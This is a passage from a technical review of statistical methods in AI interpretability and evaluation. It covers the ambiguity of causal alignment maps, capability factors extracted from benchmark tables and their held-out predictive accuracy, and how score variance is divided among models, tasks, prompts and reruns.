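These accuracies all come from held-out data. In the language-model task, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the two sets, which is a grouped split. The map for the random network then failed. For the trained network, the nonlinear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

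The paper's discussion describes this result as a general failure of the learned map to carry over to new names, but its appendix reports the failure only for the random network, which is more encouraging than the discussion implies. A map trained on a million interventions could apparently learn enough about particular names to make a random network seem to follow the algorithm, and this advantage disappeared with new names. This was one experiment on one task, so it would be useful to test whether grouped splits separate trained from random networks as clearly on other tasks.

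In another experiment, training did not find the perfect alignment that the theorem guarantees. For an equality-task algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, the nonlinear map scored near 50% on held-out data. In-sample, it scored over 99% with 1,000 training interventions but no more than 55% with 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof, and they describe the guaranteed alignment as a form of extreme overfitting.

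### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ambiguity can also come from sources other than a flexible map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own, and for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate.

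They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two hand-picked algorithms for XOR and tested whether each aligned with the network. Both aligned perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues left out the larger circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had multiple explanations.

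Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network. Two of them differ only in the output neuron, which computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the neurons that feed into it. These give different answers only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen for any of the four possible inputs. A researcher could tell the two apart by forcing both neurons to 0. Other explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, and this difference matters more to anyone who wants to edit the network.

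### Stricter comparisons and more interventions

One reply to these results is that a random network is a weak null model. Training changes a network in many ways, so beating a random copy shows only that some of those changes raised the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that this test is easy to pass and suggests several alternatives. Researchers can randomize a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained version of the network to see when a structure appeared. Several of these comparisons require no retraining, so they are practical for large models. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar null model when they built autoencoders with frozen random parts, but they randomized the tool instead of the network.

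Another reply is that researchers can restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. This gives the claim some content, because a linear map cannot be an arbitrary lookup table. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one of its tests, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A linear map may also miss a feature that the network uses but stores nonlinearly.

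Researchers can also widen the set of interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The table compares the network with three circuits that might explain it. Each circuit sets any neuron it leaves out to 0, so intervening on that neuron doesn't change the circuit's prediction.

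| System | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with neuron A, the circuit with neuron B, and the circuit with both all match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Forcing each neuron to 1 in turn rules out the first two, so only the circuit with both passes every test. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out that circuit, and it wouldn't help choose between the other two because A and B are interchangeable.

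In this example, the researchers knew which interventions would separate the candidate explanations. In a large network, backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the remaining explanations. Here, that would mean reporting that either neuron is sufficient on ordinary inputs.

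Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a network. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output, since all 85 circuits give the same answers on the inputs tested. But an engineer who removes one circuit to disable the computation may find that another circuit still performs it.

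## Benchmark scores reduced to a few capability factors

Evaluation researchers often compare many models using a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. For example, a model that does well on a mathematics benchmark usually does well on a coding benchmark too. Researchers can therefore try to reduce each model's row to a few numbers, called capability factors, that account for most of its scores.

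### Principal components and latent factors

One way to reduce benchmark scores to a few capability factors is to run PCA on them. A model's value on each principal component is then a weighted sum of its benchmark scores.

Latent factor models come from psychology, where researchers use them to study human intelligence tests. With one factor, such a model has the form

score = loading × factor + error,

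where the factor differs between models, the loading differs between benchmarks, and the error differs from cell to cell. If some models lose points on one benchmark because of its unusual answer format, the error term can absorb the loss. PCA has no separate error term, so its components pick up some of these quirks.

When p benchmarks have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation, r, the factor in a one-factor model accounts for a share r of the variance. The first principal component accounts for r + (1 − r)/p, and the extra (1 − r)/p is variation specific to single benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.73, the factor's share is 73%, while the first component's share is 75% with 12 benchmarks and 82% with three. Even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 1/p of the variance.

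### Large shares, all in-sample

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Eight unrelated benchmarks of equal variance would give at least 12.5% and 37.5%, so the scores have a lot in common. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

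Other benchmark collections give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one latent factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concluded that a popular public leaderboard seems to rank models on a single characteristic, although factor models of the leaderboard's earlier version often failed to converge.

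*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed 591 models and 12 tests. Its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in human intelligence tests. Some later work cites 85% for this study, but Ruan and colleagues attribute that figure to an earlier analysis by Ilić alone.

Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with four narrower factors beneath the general one, but it produced impossible negative variances. A single factor fit poorly. They got this result from a model with a general factor and one for knowledge and reading. They also allowed the errors of three pairs of similar tests to correlate, adding one of the pairs on the basis of fit statistics. The final model fits fairly well, but they chose it and measured its fit on the same 591 language models. Two larger samples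 gave similar results, but they came from the same collection, so they were not independent checks.

All of these shares are in-sample, so they don't show how well the factors would predict other scores.

### Predictions that researchers registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues used their components for prediction. An ordinary scaling law needs many training runs that follow one recipe, and few researchers can afford them. Their "observational scaling laws" instead combine public models from different developers, using two relationships:

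capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν, and

log-odds of a correct answer = β × capability + α.

Here capability means a model's position on the three components, which the researchers calculate from its benchmark scores. θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute, while α and β depend on the task and are the same for every family. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

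To test extrapolation, they fitted the second relationship to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the other 30. They calculated the components from those 47 models alone. On four tasks that other researchers had described as hard to predict from small models, predictions from the components had much lower errors than predictions from training compute. A similar test used two benchmarks of tasks that require many steps of action, but held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other.

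Some of their choices could still have favored the models they had. They kept three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because too many of the models used for fitting already had nearly perfect scores.

In May 2024 they therefore published their fitted formulas and promised to check them on new models four months later. By September 1 they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. They report that the formulas extrapolated accurately to these models on the same four tasks: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

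This is much stronger evidence than an explained variance of 97%, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not exist yet. It supports a limited claim, though, because the researchers needed each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks to predict its score on another task. They did not forecast how capable the next models would be. Some of the predictions were also easy. Once a logistic curve is close to 100%, it predicts a nearly perfect score for every stronger model, and a very large model should have no trouble with three-digit subtraction.

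### Withholding one subtask at a time

In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested both kinds of factor on a larger collection of 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. In a standard latent factor model with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the communal variance (the variance that the factors explain together). The logarithm of a model's parameter count predicted this factor with an R² of 0.474. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is a proxy for size.

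The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Size leaves more than half of the factor's variance unexplained. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. (Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since it leaves out the amount of training data, so scale in a broader sense may explain more.)

Kearns proposes a "structured" model, which lets size influence the factors and converts scores to a log-odds scale. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance, so no single factor dominates. A version with converted scores but no size variable gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion alone was enough to remove the dominant factor, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size.

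For the held-out test, Kearns withheld one subtask and estimated each model's factors from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression from those factors to the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask, and used it to predict the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the converted scale, averaged over subtasks. The last two columns exclude temporal sequences, a subtask in which the model works out when a person was free during the day.

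| Predictor | Lowest 80%, all 19 | Top 20%, all 19 | Lowest 80%, 18 subtasks | Top 20%, 18 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 | 0.860 | 0.995 |
| Structured model | 0.860 | 1.156 | 0.814 | 0.894 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 | 1.623 | 2.354 |

Kearns argues that principal components overfit the benchmarks because they have no error term, and the abstract reports higher predictive accuracy for the structured model. On average, the components' error does rise more than the structured model's between the fitted and held-out scores. But the difference between the two methods' held-out errors is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's test treated the errors as two independent samples, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test on the thesis's figures gives p ≈ 0.18, also not significant.

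The temporal sequences subtask accounts for most of the difference. Its held-out error was 10.087 with principal components and 5.879 with the structured model. Without it, the structured model's advantage shrinks from 0.317 to 0.101. The log-odds conversion may have exaggerated this subtask's influence, because it stretches differences near the top of the scale. On a question with four options, the converted distance from 90% to 99% accuracy is almost three times the distance from 80% to 90%.

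On 12 of the 19 subtasks, principal components predicted the top scores more accurately than they predicted the scores used for fitting. The average error rose because of a few large failures, mainly on temporal sequences and on a logic task called "web of lies". Overfitting in the regression cannot explain these failures, since it had only six parameters and was fitted to about 3,500 models. Selecting the test models by score may have contributed, because the models with the highest scores on a subtask include some that were lucky on it, and any predictor will tend to underestimate those. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by choosing the held-out models by compute.

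Another weakness of the comparison between the two methods is that Kearns calculated the principal components from raw scores and the structured factors from converted ones, so any real advantage could come from the conversion rather than the error term. Size alone did clearly worse, with more than twice the held-out error of either method, which suggests that the factors contain useful information beyond parameter count.

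### Why another factor can make predictions worse

Adding a factor, like raising the degree of Shalizi's polynomials, can lower explained variance on held-out data even though it never lowers explained variance in-sample.

A team tests the same models twice on the same seven benchmarks. In the first run, the seven principal components explain 76%, 12%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 2% and 1% of the variance. The first two reflect lasting differences between the models. The other five are noise, which makes up 12% of the variance in each run and is unrelated from one run to the next. The team fits its factors to the first run and uses them to predict the second.

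| Number of factors | Variance explained, first run | Variance explained, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |

The third factor fits noise that accounts for 4% of the variance, which lowers the error by 4 points in the first run and raises it by 4 points in the second. Two factors are therefore best, even though the in-sample fit keeps improving as more are added.

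In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used held-out error to choose the number of factors for a table of 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks. They hid some of the published scores, filled in the table with different numbers of factors, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. The error was lowest with two factors, both for raw scores and on a log-odds scale, and rose when more were added.

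Extra factors are harmful here mainly because the data are sparse. The table has 11,172 cells but only 2,604 published scores. A k-factor model of the table has k × (84 + 133 − k) free parameters, which is 430 for two factors, 1,060 for five and 2,070 for ten. With ten factors, the model has nearly as many parameters as there are scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at parts of the table with no missing scores, where two components always explained more than 90% of the variance. These parts are small, so their scores can vary in only a few dimensions. The last column shows the lowest share of the variance that the top two components could explain.

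| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components | Lowest possible for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The observed shares are well above these minimums. But six models are too few to show much about how many factors 84 models need, so the held-out test is better evidence.

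### BenchPress and newly released models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress on this result. It converts percentage scores to log-odds, then adds an offset for each model and each benchmark and a correction based on two factors. Because of the offset, it uses three numbers per model instead of two. Its median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for predicting each benchmark's average for every model.

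BenchPress's median error was 4.6 points, but some errors were large. Intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the true scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

In-sample fit did not reliably predict these errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured how well two factors reproduced each benchmark's column and each model's row, and neither measure was significantly related to held-out error at their threshold of 0.01. However, they filled the missing cells with average values before measuring the fit, so both measures are crude for such a sparse table.

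In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores from each new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, so revealing more scores lowers the median error even if the actual predictions don't improve. The table shows how this affects models with different numbers of published scores.

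| Model | Published scores | Error, 1 revealed | Error, 5 revealed | Error, 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. With ten revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 actual prediction errors, so the 0.5 is not a typical prediction error. For a model with 34 scores, the midpoint of the group, the reported figure falls at about the 43rd percentile of the actual prediction errors with five scores revealed and about the 31st with ten. The result for five scores is therefore only slightly too favorable. Models with many scores give a more realistic estimate of the gain from revealing ten.

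There is weaker evidence for a separate claim, that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.93 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose those benchmarks by searching for the set with the lowest error on the same table, and they warn that the result does not show how the set would do elsewhere. In an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the BenchPress method itself had a median error of 4.43 points.

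### Near-copies and missing scores

Public leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same model. If a copy of a held-out model remains in the fitted data, a predictor can do well by repeating the copy's scores, whether or not any general factor exists. Copies also give popular model families more influence over the factors. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and models no longer on the leaderboard. Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results, so they contain less independent information than 4,395 unrelated models would.

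Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one version of each model and then tested whether the remaining related models explained their result. They removed the 17 newest models from the table and predicted each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores, so no prediction could rely on a related recent model. Two factors still gave the lowest error on the log-odds scale. For raw scores, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

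Near-copies among the benchmarks are harder to avoid. The table includes several editions of the same mathematics competitions, and two halves of a test of factual errors that correlate at 0.997. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every benchmark that correlated strongly with the one they were predicting, the error rose significantly. Some of BenchPress's accuracy therefore comes from close pairs of benchmarks. That accuracy is useful to someone who wants to skip an evaluation, but it is weaker evidence that the scores reflect two broad capabilities.

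About 77% of the table's cells are empty, and not at random. Developers choose which results to publish, popular models appear on popular benchmarks, and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks than older ones. A held-out test can only hide published scores. If developers tend to leave out benchmarks on which their models do unusually badly, BenchPress will be less accurate on the empty cells than on the hidden ones, and no test within this table can measure the difference.

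Missing scores also affect which method works best. Ruan and colleagues used their method on an almost complete table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied it to their own table, the median error was 5.94 points using the eight benchmarks with the most scores and 12.17 points using the whole table with the missing scores filled in first. They still consider the method the better choice for predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models.

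### Whether the factors are abilities

Accurate predictions show that scores follow a pattern, but different explanations can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's mathematics score is g + h, its language score is g − h, and its physics score is g + 0.5h, where g is a general ability and h is a leaning toward mathematics. A researcher could instead say that there is no general ability, only a mathematical ability m and a linguistic ability l, and that the physics score is 0.75m + 0.25l. If m = g + h and l = g − h, the two accounts predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. This is another case of non-identifiability, and no held-out score can show which account is right.

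The published factors differ. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, mathematics and coding are on the same side of the second component, while in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, coding and competition mathematics are on opposite sides. Both teams predicted held-out scores well, so good predictions did not require agreement on what the second factor is.

A strong first factor does not require a general ability either. Ten skills could have nothing in common except that larger training runs improve all of them. If training scale accounts for three quarters of the variance in each skill, every pair will correlate at 0.75, and the first component will explain 77.5% of the variance, close to the figure from Ruan and colleagues. Among models of the same scale, both the correlations and the factor would disappear. Kearns still found correlations after adjusting for size, but differences in the amount and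 quality of training data could produce them.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement (what a model has learned). They also note that their tests were fairly similar, which may have inflated the factor's share. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that individual correlations can mislead. In their table, scores on a benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web search correlate at 0.99, but only five models have both scores, and all five are leading models that differ mainly in overall strength.

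Changing a model would be more informative than observing more scores. If developers trained a model further on mathematics alone and its scores improved on every benchmark that loads highly on the general factor, that would strengthen the case for a shared ability. If only the mathematics scores improved, the factor would look more like a by-product of how developers usually train models, and its predictions could fail for a model trained in an unusual way. Kearns acknowledges that the thesis's data are purely observational and suggests intervening inside the networks as a next step.

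## Dividing the variance in evaluation scores among causes

Some evaluation studies extract capability factors from a table of scores without naming the causes in advance. Others start with named causes, such as the model, the task, the wording of the prompt and chance differences between reruns, and report the percentage of the variance in scores that each accounts for. A team can use these percentages to decide whether to add tasks, prompts or reruns.

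### Variance components

The usual method comes from generalizability theory, which treats each test score as an overall average plus several separate effects. Suppose two models each attempt two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 65 | 35 | 50 |

The models' averages are 10 points above and below the overall average, and the tasks' averages are 15 points above and below it. Adding these effects to the overall average predicts 75 for Model A on the first task, which is 5 points too high, and the other three predictions are also off by 5. These errors are the interaction between model and task. The squared effects average 100 for the model, 225 for the task and 25 for the interaction, which add up to 350, the variance of the four scores. The model therefore accounts for 29% of the variance, the task for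 64% and the interaction for 7%.

Those percentages describe only these four scores. A variance component estimates how much an effect would vary across the wider population of models or tasks that the sample represents. Estimating it involves dividing by the number of levels minus one and subtracting the differences between averages that the remainder would produce by chance. The components here are 150, 400 and 100, or 23%, 62% and 15%, although two models are far too few for a reliable estimate. If each model attempts each task only once, the remainder combines the interaction with rerun noise, and separating them requires repeated runs.

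*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the assumptions behind dividing score variance among causes. The prompt variants and reruns must be interchangeable, and the effects must be additive and independent of each other. Averaging over more items, prompts and reruns shrinks the error from those sources, but the effect of choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method shrinks only if the team also averages over several of those.

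The share of variance that matters depends on how a team will use the scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models from different providers scored the same calls on traits such as sentiment and integrity. On average, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, consistent differences between providers for 33.4%, and the remainder for 32.2%. If a provider scores every call too high by the same amount, the ranking of the calls doesn't change, so only the remainder makes a ranking less reliable. With these average shares, the reliability of a ranking from one model would be 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2), or 0.52. Averaging all seven models divides the remainder by seven and raises the reliability to 0.88. The shares varied widely by trait, with differences between calls accounting for 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 13% in integrity.

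Reruns alone can give false confidence, because agreement between reruns of one model with one prompt generalizes only to that model and prompt (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that, for several models on a coding benchmark, repetition could not remove 59% to 95% of the score variance, depending on the model. Even unlimited reruns would therefore reduce the standard error of a model's average by only 23% at the low end of that range and 3% at the high end. Reducing it further would take more coding problems.

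### Credit that depends on the order

When every model attempts every task equally often, the model and task effects are uncorrelated and their shares don't depend on which one the analyst considers first. Many evaluation data sets lack this balance, or include a measured quantity, such as answer length, that correlates with the other factors. Analysts then often use sequential attribution, which adds the factors one at a time and credits each with the increase in R² it produces.

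Suppose two predictors correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.6 with the outcome. Either predictor alone explains 0.6², or 0.36, of the variance. Together they explain

(0.36 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.40.

Whichever predictor enters first gets 0.36, and the other gets 0.04, so an analyst could report that either one matters nine times as much as the other, depending on the order.

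The Shapley average, which comes from game theory, is the mean of a predictor's credit over every possible order of entry. Here it gives each predictor 0.20. This removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it is still a convention for splitting shared credit, and it can give credit to a predictor that adds nothing to the others. If the first predictor's correlation with the outcome were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the best equation would give the second a weight of zero. The second would still explain 0.36 of the variance when it entered first, so its Shapley share would be 0.18 out of a total of 0.56.

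### Reruns in ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration of its benchmark suite 30 times. It compared 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The strategies ranged from asking for a direct answer to searching a tree of partial solutions. The six tasks covered mathematics, science, coding, question answering and sonnets.

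They divided the variance in scores on individual questions by entering factors in a fixed order: benchmark and system (the model or strategy), their interaction, question difficulty, the interaction between system and question, repeats, and finally the number of tokens used. They put token use last so that it would not be assigned variance due to the task or system. It accounted for 5.7% of the variance among strategies and 0.8% among models. If they had entered it first, its share among strategies might have been much larger, because tree searches use far more tokens than direct answers.

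The factors together accounted for 75.2% of the variance among strategies and 73.3% among models, which Potatmitis and colleagues call structured variance. They attribute only 1.2% and 0.6%, respectively, to repeats, and conclude that rerun noise is not the main source of variation.

However, their repeat term covers only shifts in a whole run's average. If a model answers one question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, and does the reverse on another question, its average stays the same and the repeat term does not include either change. The analysis had already accounted for each system's usual performance on each question, so the unexplained 24.8% and 26.7% appear to be mostly differences between reruns of the same system on the same question. Chance also accounts for part of the small repeat share. With 50 to 109 questions per task, independent luck on each question would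 give the repeat term about 0.3% of the variance even if no run were better overall than another.

Variation between runs can change a ranking even when it is a small share of the total variance. Most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and questions, which don't affect which system wins because every system faces them. On the question-answering task HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token each time, did not noticeably reduce the variation between runs.

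The 30 repeats are good evidence about how much these systems vary. They don't test whether the shares would be similar for a new model or task, and the fixed order determines how the variance is divided among correlated factors.

### Architecture and the scoring of explanations

Interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders, such as those Korznikov and colleagues used, rate a language model's description of each latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scores depend on the scoring procedure rather than the autoencoder's architecture. They compared scores across four text collections, five random draws of example passages, two models that write the descriptions, four wordings of each description (an original and three paraphrases) and three architectures. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

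The table shows how they divided the variance in detection scores, which measure how well a description helps a model pick out the passages that activate the latent. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Source | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 60% [47, 72] | 46% [37, 57] |
| Draw of examples | 20% [16, 24] | 17% [15, 19] |
| Describing model | 11% [6, 18] | 9% [7, 10] |
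| Wording | 8% [5, 12] | 13% [8, 20] |
| Architecture | 1% [0, 3] | 15% [9, 23] |

For both language models, the four procedural choices together account for more of the variance than architecture does, on this score and on the other three in the study. But architecture's share is negligible for Pythia, and for Apertus it is larger than the shares of wording and the describing model. The two models' intervals for architecture's share don't overlap, so a researcher who studied only Pythia would have underestimated architecture's share for Apertus.

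The intervals are useful, but they probably describe uncertainty about these three architectures rather than about architectures in general. Three architectures provide very little information about a population. If architecture effects were normally distributed, a 95% interval for their variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it, even if the researchers measured each effect perfectly.

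The shares are also uncertain because each experiment varied one factor at a time, so the analysis cannot estimate most interactions. Van der Ben and colleagues call the shares approximate. Architecture's share of the detection variance for Apertus is 11% in the main text but 15% in the full table. The statistical model has a term for lasting differences between latents, but the five shares add up to 100% without it. The percentages therefore seem to divide only the variance from the procedure and the architecture.

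The 15% for Apertus may not be due to architecture. BatchTopK had an average detection score of 0.70, and the other two architectures averaged about 0.62. But BatchTopK averaged 0.70 in the experiment on wording and 0.62 in the experiment on describing models, with what appear to be the same baseline settings. Some other difference between experiments, such as which latents the researchers sampled, could affect scores as much as architecture supposedly does.

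The study's warning about single draws of examples doesn't depend on the exact shares of variance. For one Pythia latent, five draws produced almost identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the descriptions' scores on another measure, the correlation between predicted and actual activation, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

### Models and scaffolds in scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out scientific tasks, such as identifying an unknown molecule or running a simulation. The agents combined three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model and passes its requests to tools. The agents completed more than 25,000 runs in eight domains.

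The researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from separate test questions. They then fitted regressions that predict an agent's success from these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the problem, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. They compared eight versions and chose the one that predicted best in approximate leave-one-out validation. This method estimates how well a regression would predict each observation if fitted to all the others, without refitting it each time.

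In the chosen regression, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the combination of domain and breadth for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the detail of the tool descriptions for 0.1%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines performance and that improving scaffolds alone will not fix the agents' poor reasoning.

Each observation is the number of successes for one combination of model, task, scaffold and other settings. When the validation leaves one observation out, the remaining data still include the same model on the same task with the other scaffold or a different level of detail. The validation therefore supports choosing this regression over the other seven for predicting similar combinations, but it doesn't test predictions for a fourth model or a new task.

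Good predictions don't determine the shares either. In the example with two correlated predictors, the fitted equation makes the same predictions, and so gets the same validation score, whether the analyst credits the predictors with 0.36 and 0.04 or with 0.20 each. Knowledge and reasoning ability may well be correlated across models too. Reporting the shares from all eight regressions would show how much the shares depend on the choice of regression.

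The 41.4% that the abstract presents as the base model's share can also include some differences between domains. This is because the reasoning ability term has a separate value for each model in each domain, and its effect can vary with the domain and the breadth of the problem.

The study included only two scaffolds, which both let the model call tools in a loop and differ mainly in how the model writes its requests. In ReasonBENCH, where the strategies differed much more, average scores with the same model ranged from 0.09 to 0.45. The 1.5% is good evidence that switching between the study's two scaffolds matters little, but it is weak evidence about scaffolds that work differently. The study's other evidence for its conclusion, including an experiment that gave agents parts of earlier successful runs, doesn't depend on these percentages.

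### Dividing predictive accuracy on held-out data

None of these studies divides accuracy on held-out data among its causes. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, provides a way to do this for a regression whose weights are already fixed. Let y be the outcome, ŷ the prediction, and ŷⱼ the part of the prediction that comes from predictor j, which is its weight times its value. The contribution of predictor j is

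Cⱼ = 2 Cov(y, ŷⱼ) − Cov(ŷ, ŷⱼ).

The first term is larger the more a predictor moves with the outcome. The second subtracts the predictor's share of the variance of the predictions, because that variance adds to the squared error. The contributions add up exactly to Var(y) − Var(y − ŷ), the reduction in squared error compared with predicting the mean. Dividing them by Var(y) gives shares of R², which can be negative. Hentschel also derives standard errors for them.

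In the first example above, least squares gives each predictor a weight of 1/3 if all the variables have a variance of 1. Each contribution is 0.20, for a total of 0.40. Suppose that on new data the second predictor's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing else changes. Its contribution becomes 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, while the first predictor's stays at 0.20. The held-out R² is therefore 0.20, and the method attributes the whole drop to the second predictor.

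Hentschel shows that for least squares in-sample, these contributions equal the older Pratt measure, which multiplies each weight by the predictor's covariance with the outcome. They also equal a Shapley average that keeps the weights fixed. They can differ from the Shapley average described earlier, which refits the equation for each set of predictors. That average gave the useless predictor 0.18, but Hentschel's method gives it zero because its weight is zero.

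The agreement with Pratt's measure does not hold outside the estimation sample. Hentschel simulated regressions with five predictors, using 500 cases for fitting and 500 for evaluation. The largest difference between the two methods in any predictor's share was typically 1.5 percentage points when the true R² was 0.60, and 59 points when it was 0.02. Shares are unstable when the total is very small, so reporting the contributions themselves is safer.

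A predictor's contribution doesn't measure how R² would change without it. In the example, the second predictor contributes zero on the new data, but deleting its part of the prediction would raise R² from 0.20 to 0.29. Its connection to the outcome is weaker in the new data, so its weight of 1/3 is too large and adds excess variance to the prediction. The method splits the resulting loss in R² between the two correlated predictors.

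The standard errors treat the fitted weights as fixed, so they leave out how much the contributions would change if someone refitted the regression to another sample. The regression version subtracts the evaluation sample's averages from the outcomes and predictions, so it would not detect an equation that overestimated every new score by ten points. The division also depends on how the analyst splits the prediction into parts, which is straightforward for a linear regression but less so for a neural network.

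Hentschel's examples with real data use random halves of data sets on house prices and incomes, so they don't test new groups. But the formula works for any evaluation sample, and a second version handles yes-or-no outcomes like the agents' successes and failures. Ríos-García and colleagues could fit their regression to two of their language models and divide its accuracy on the third among the causes, although two models may be too few to fit it well.

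## How often decompositions fail and why

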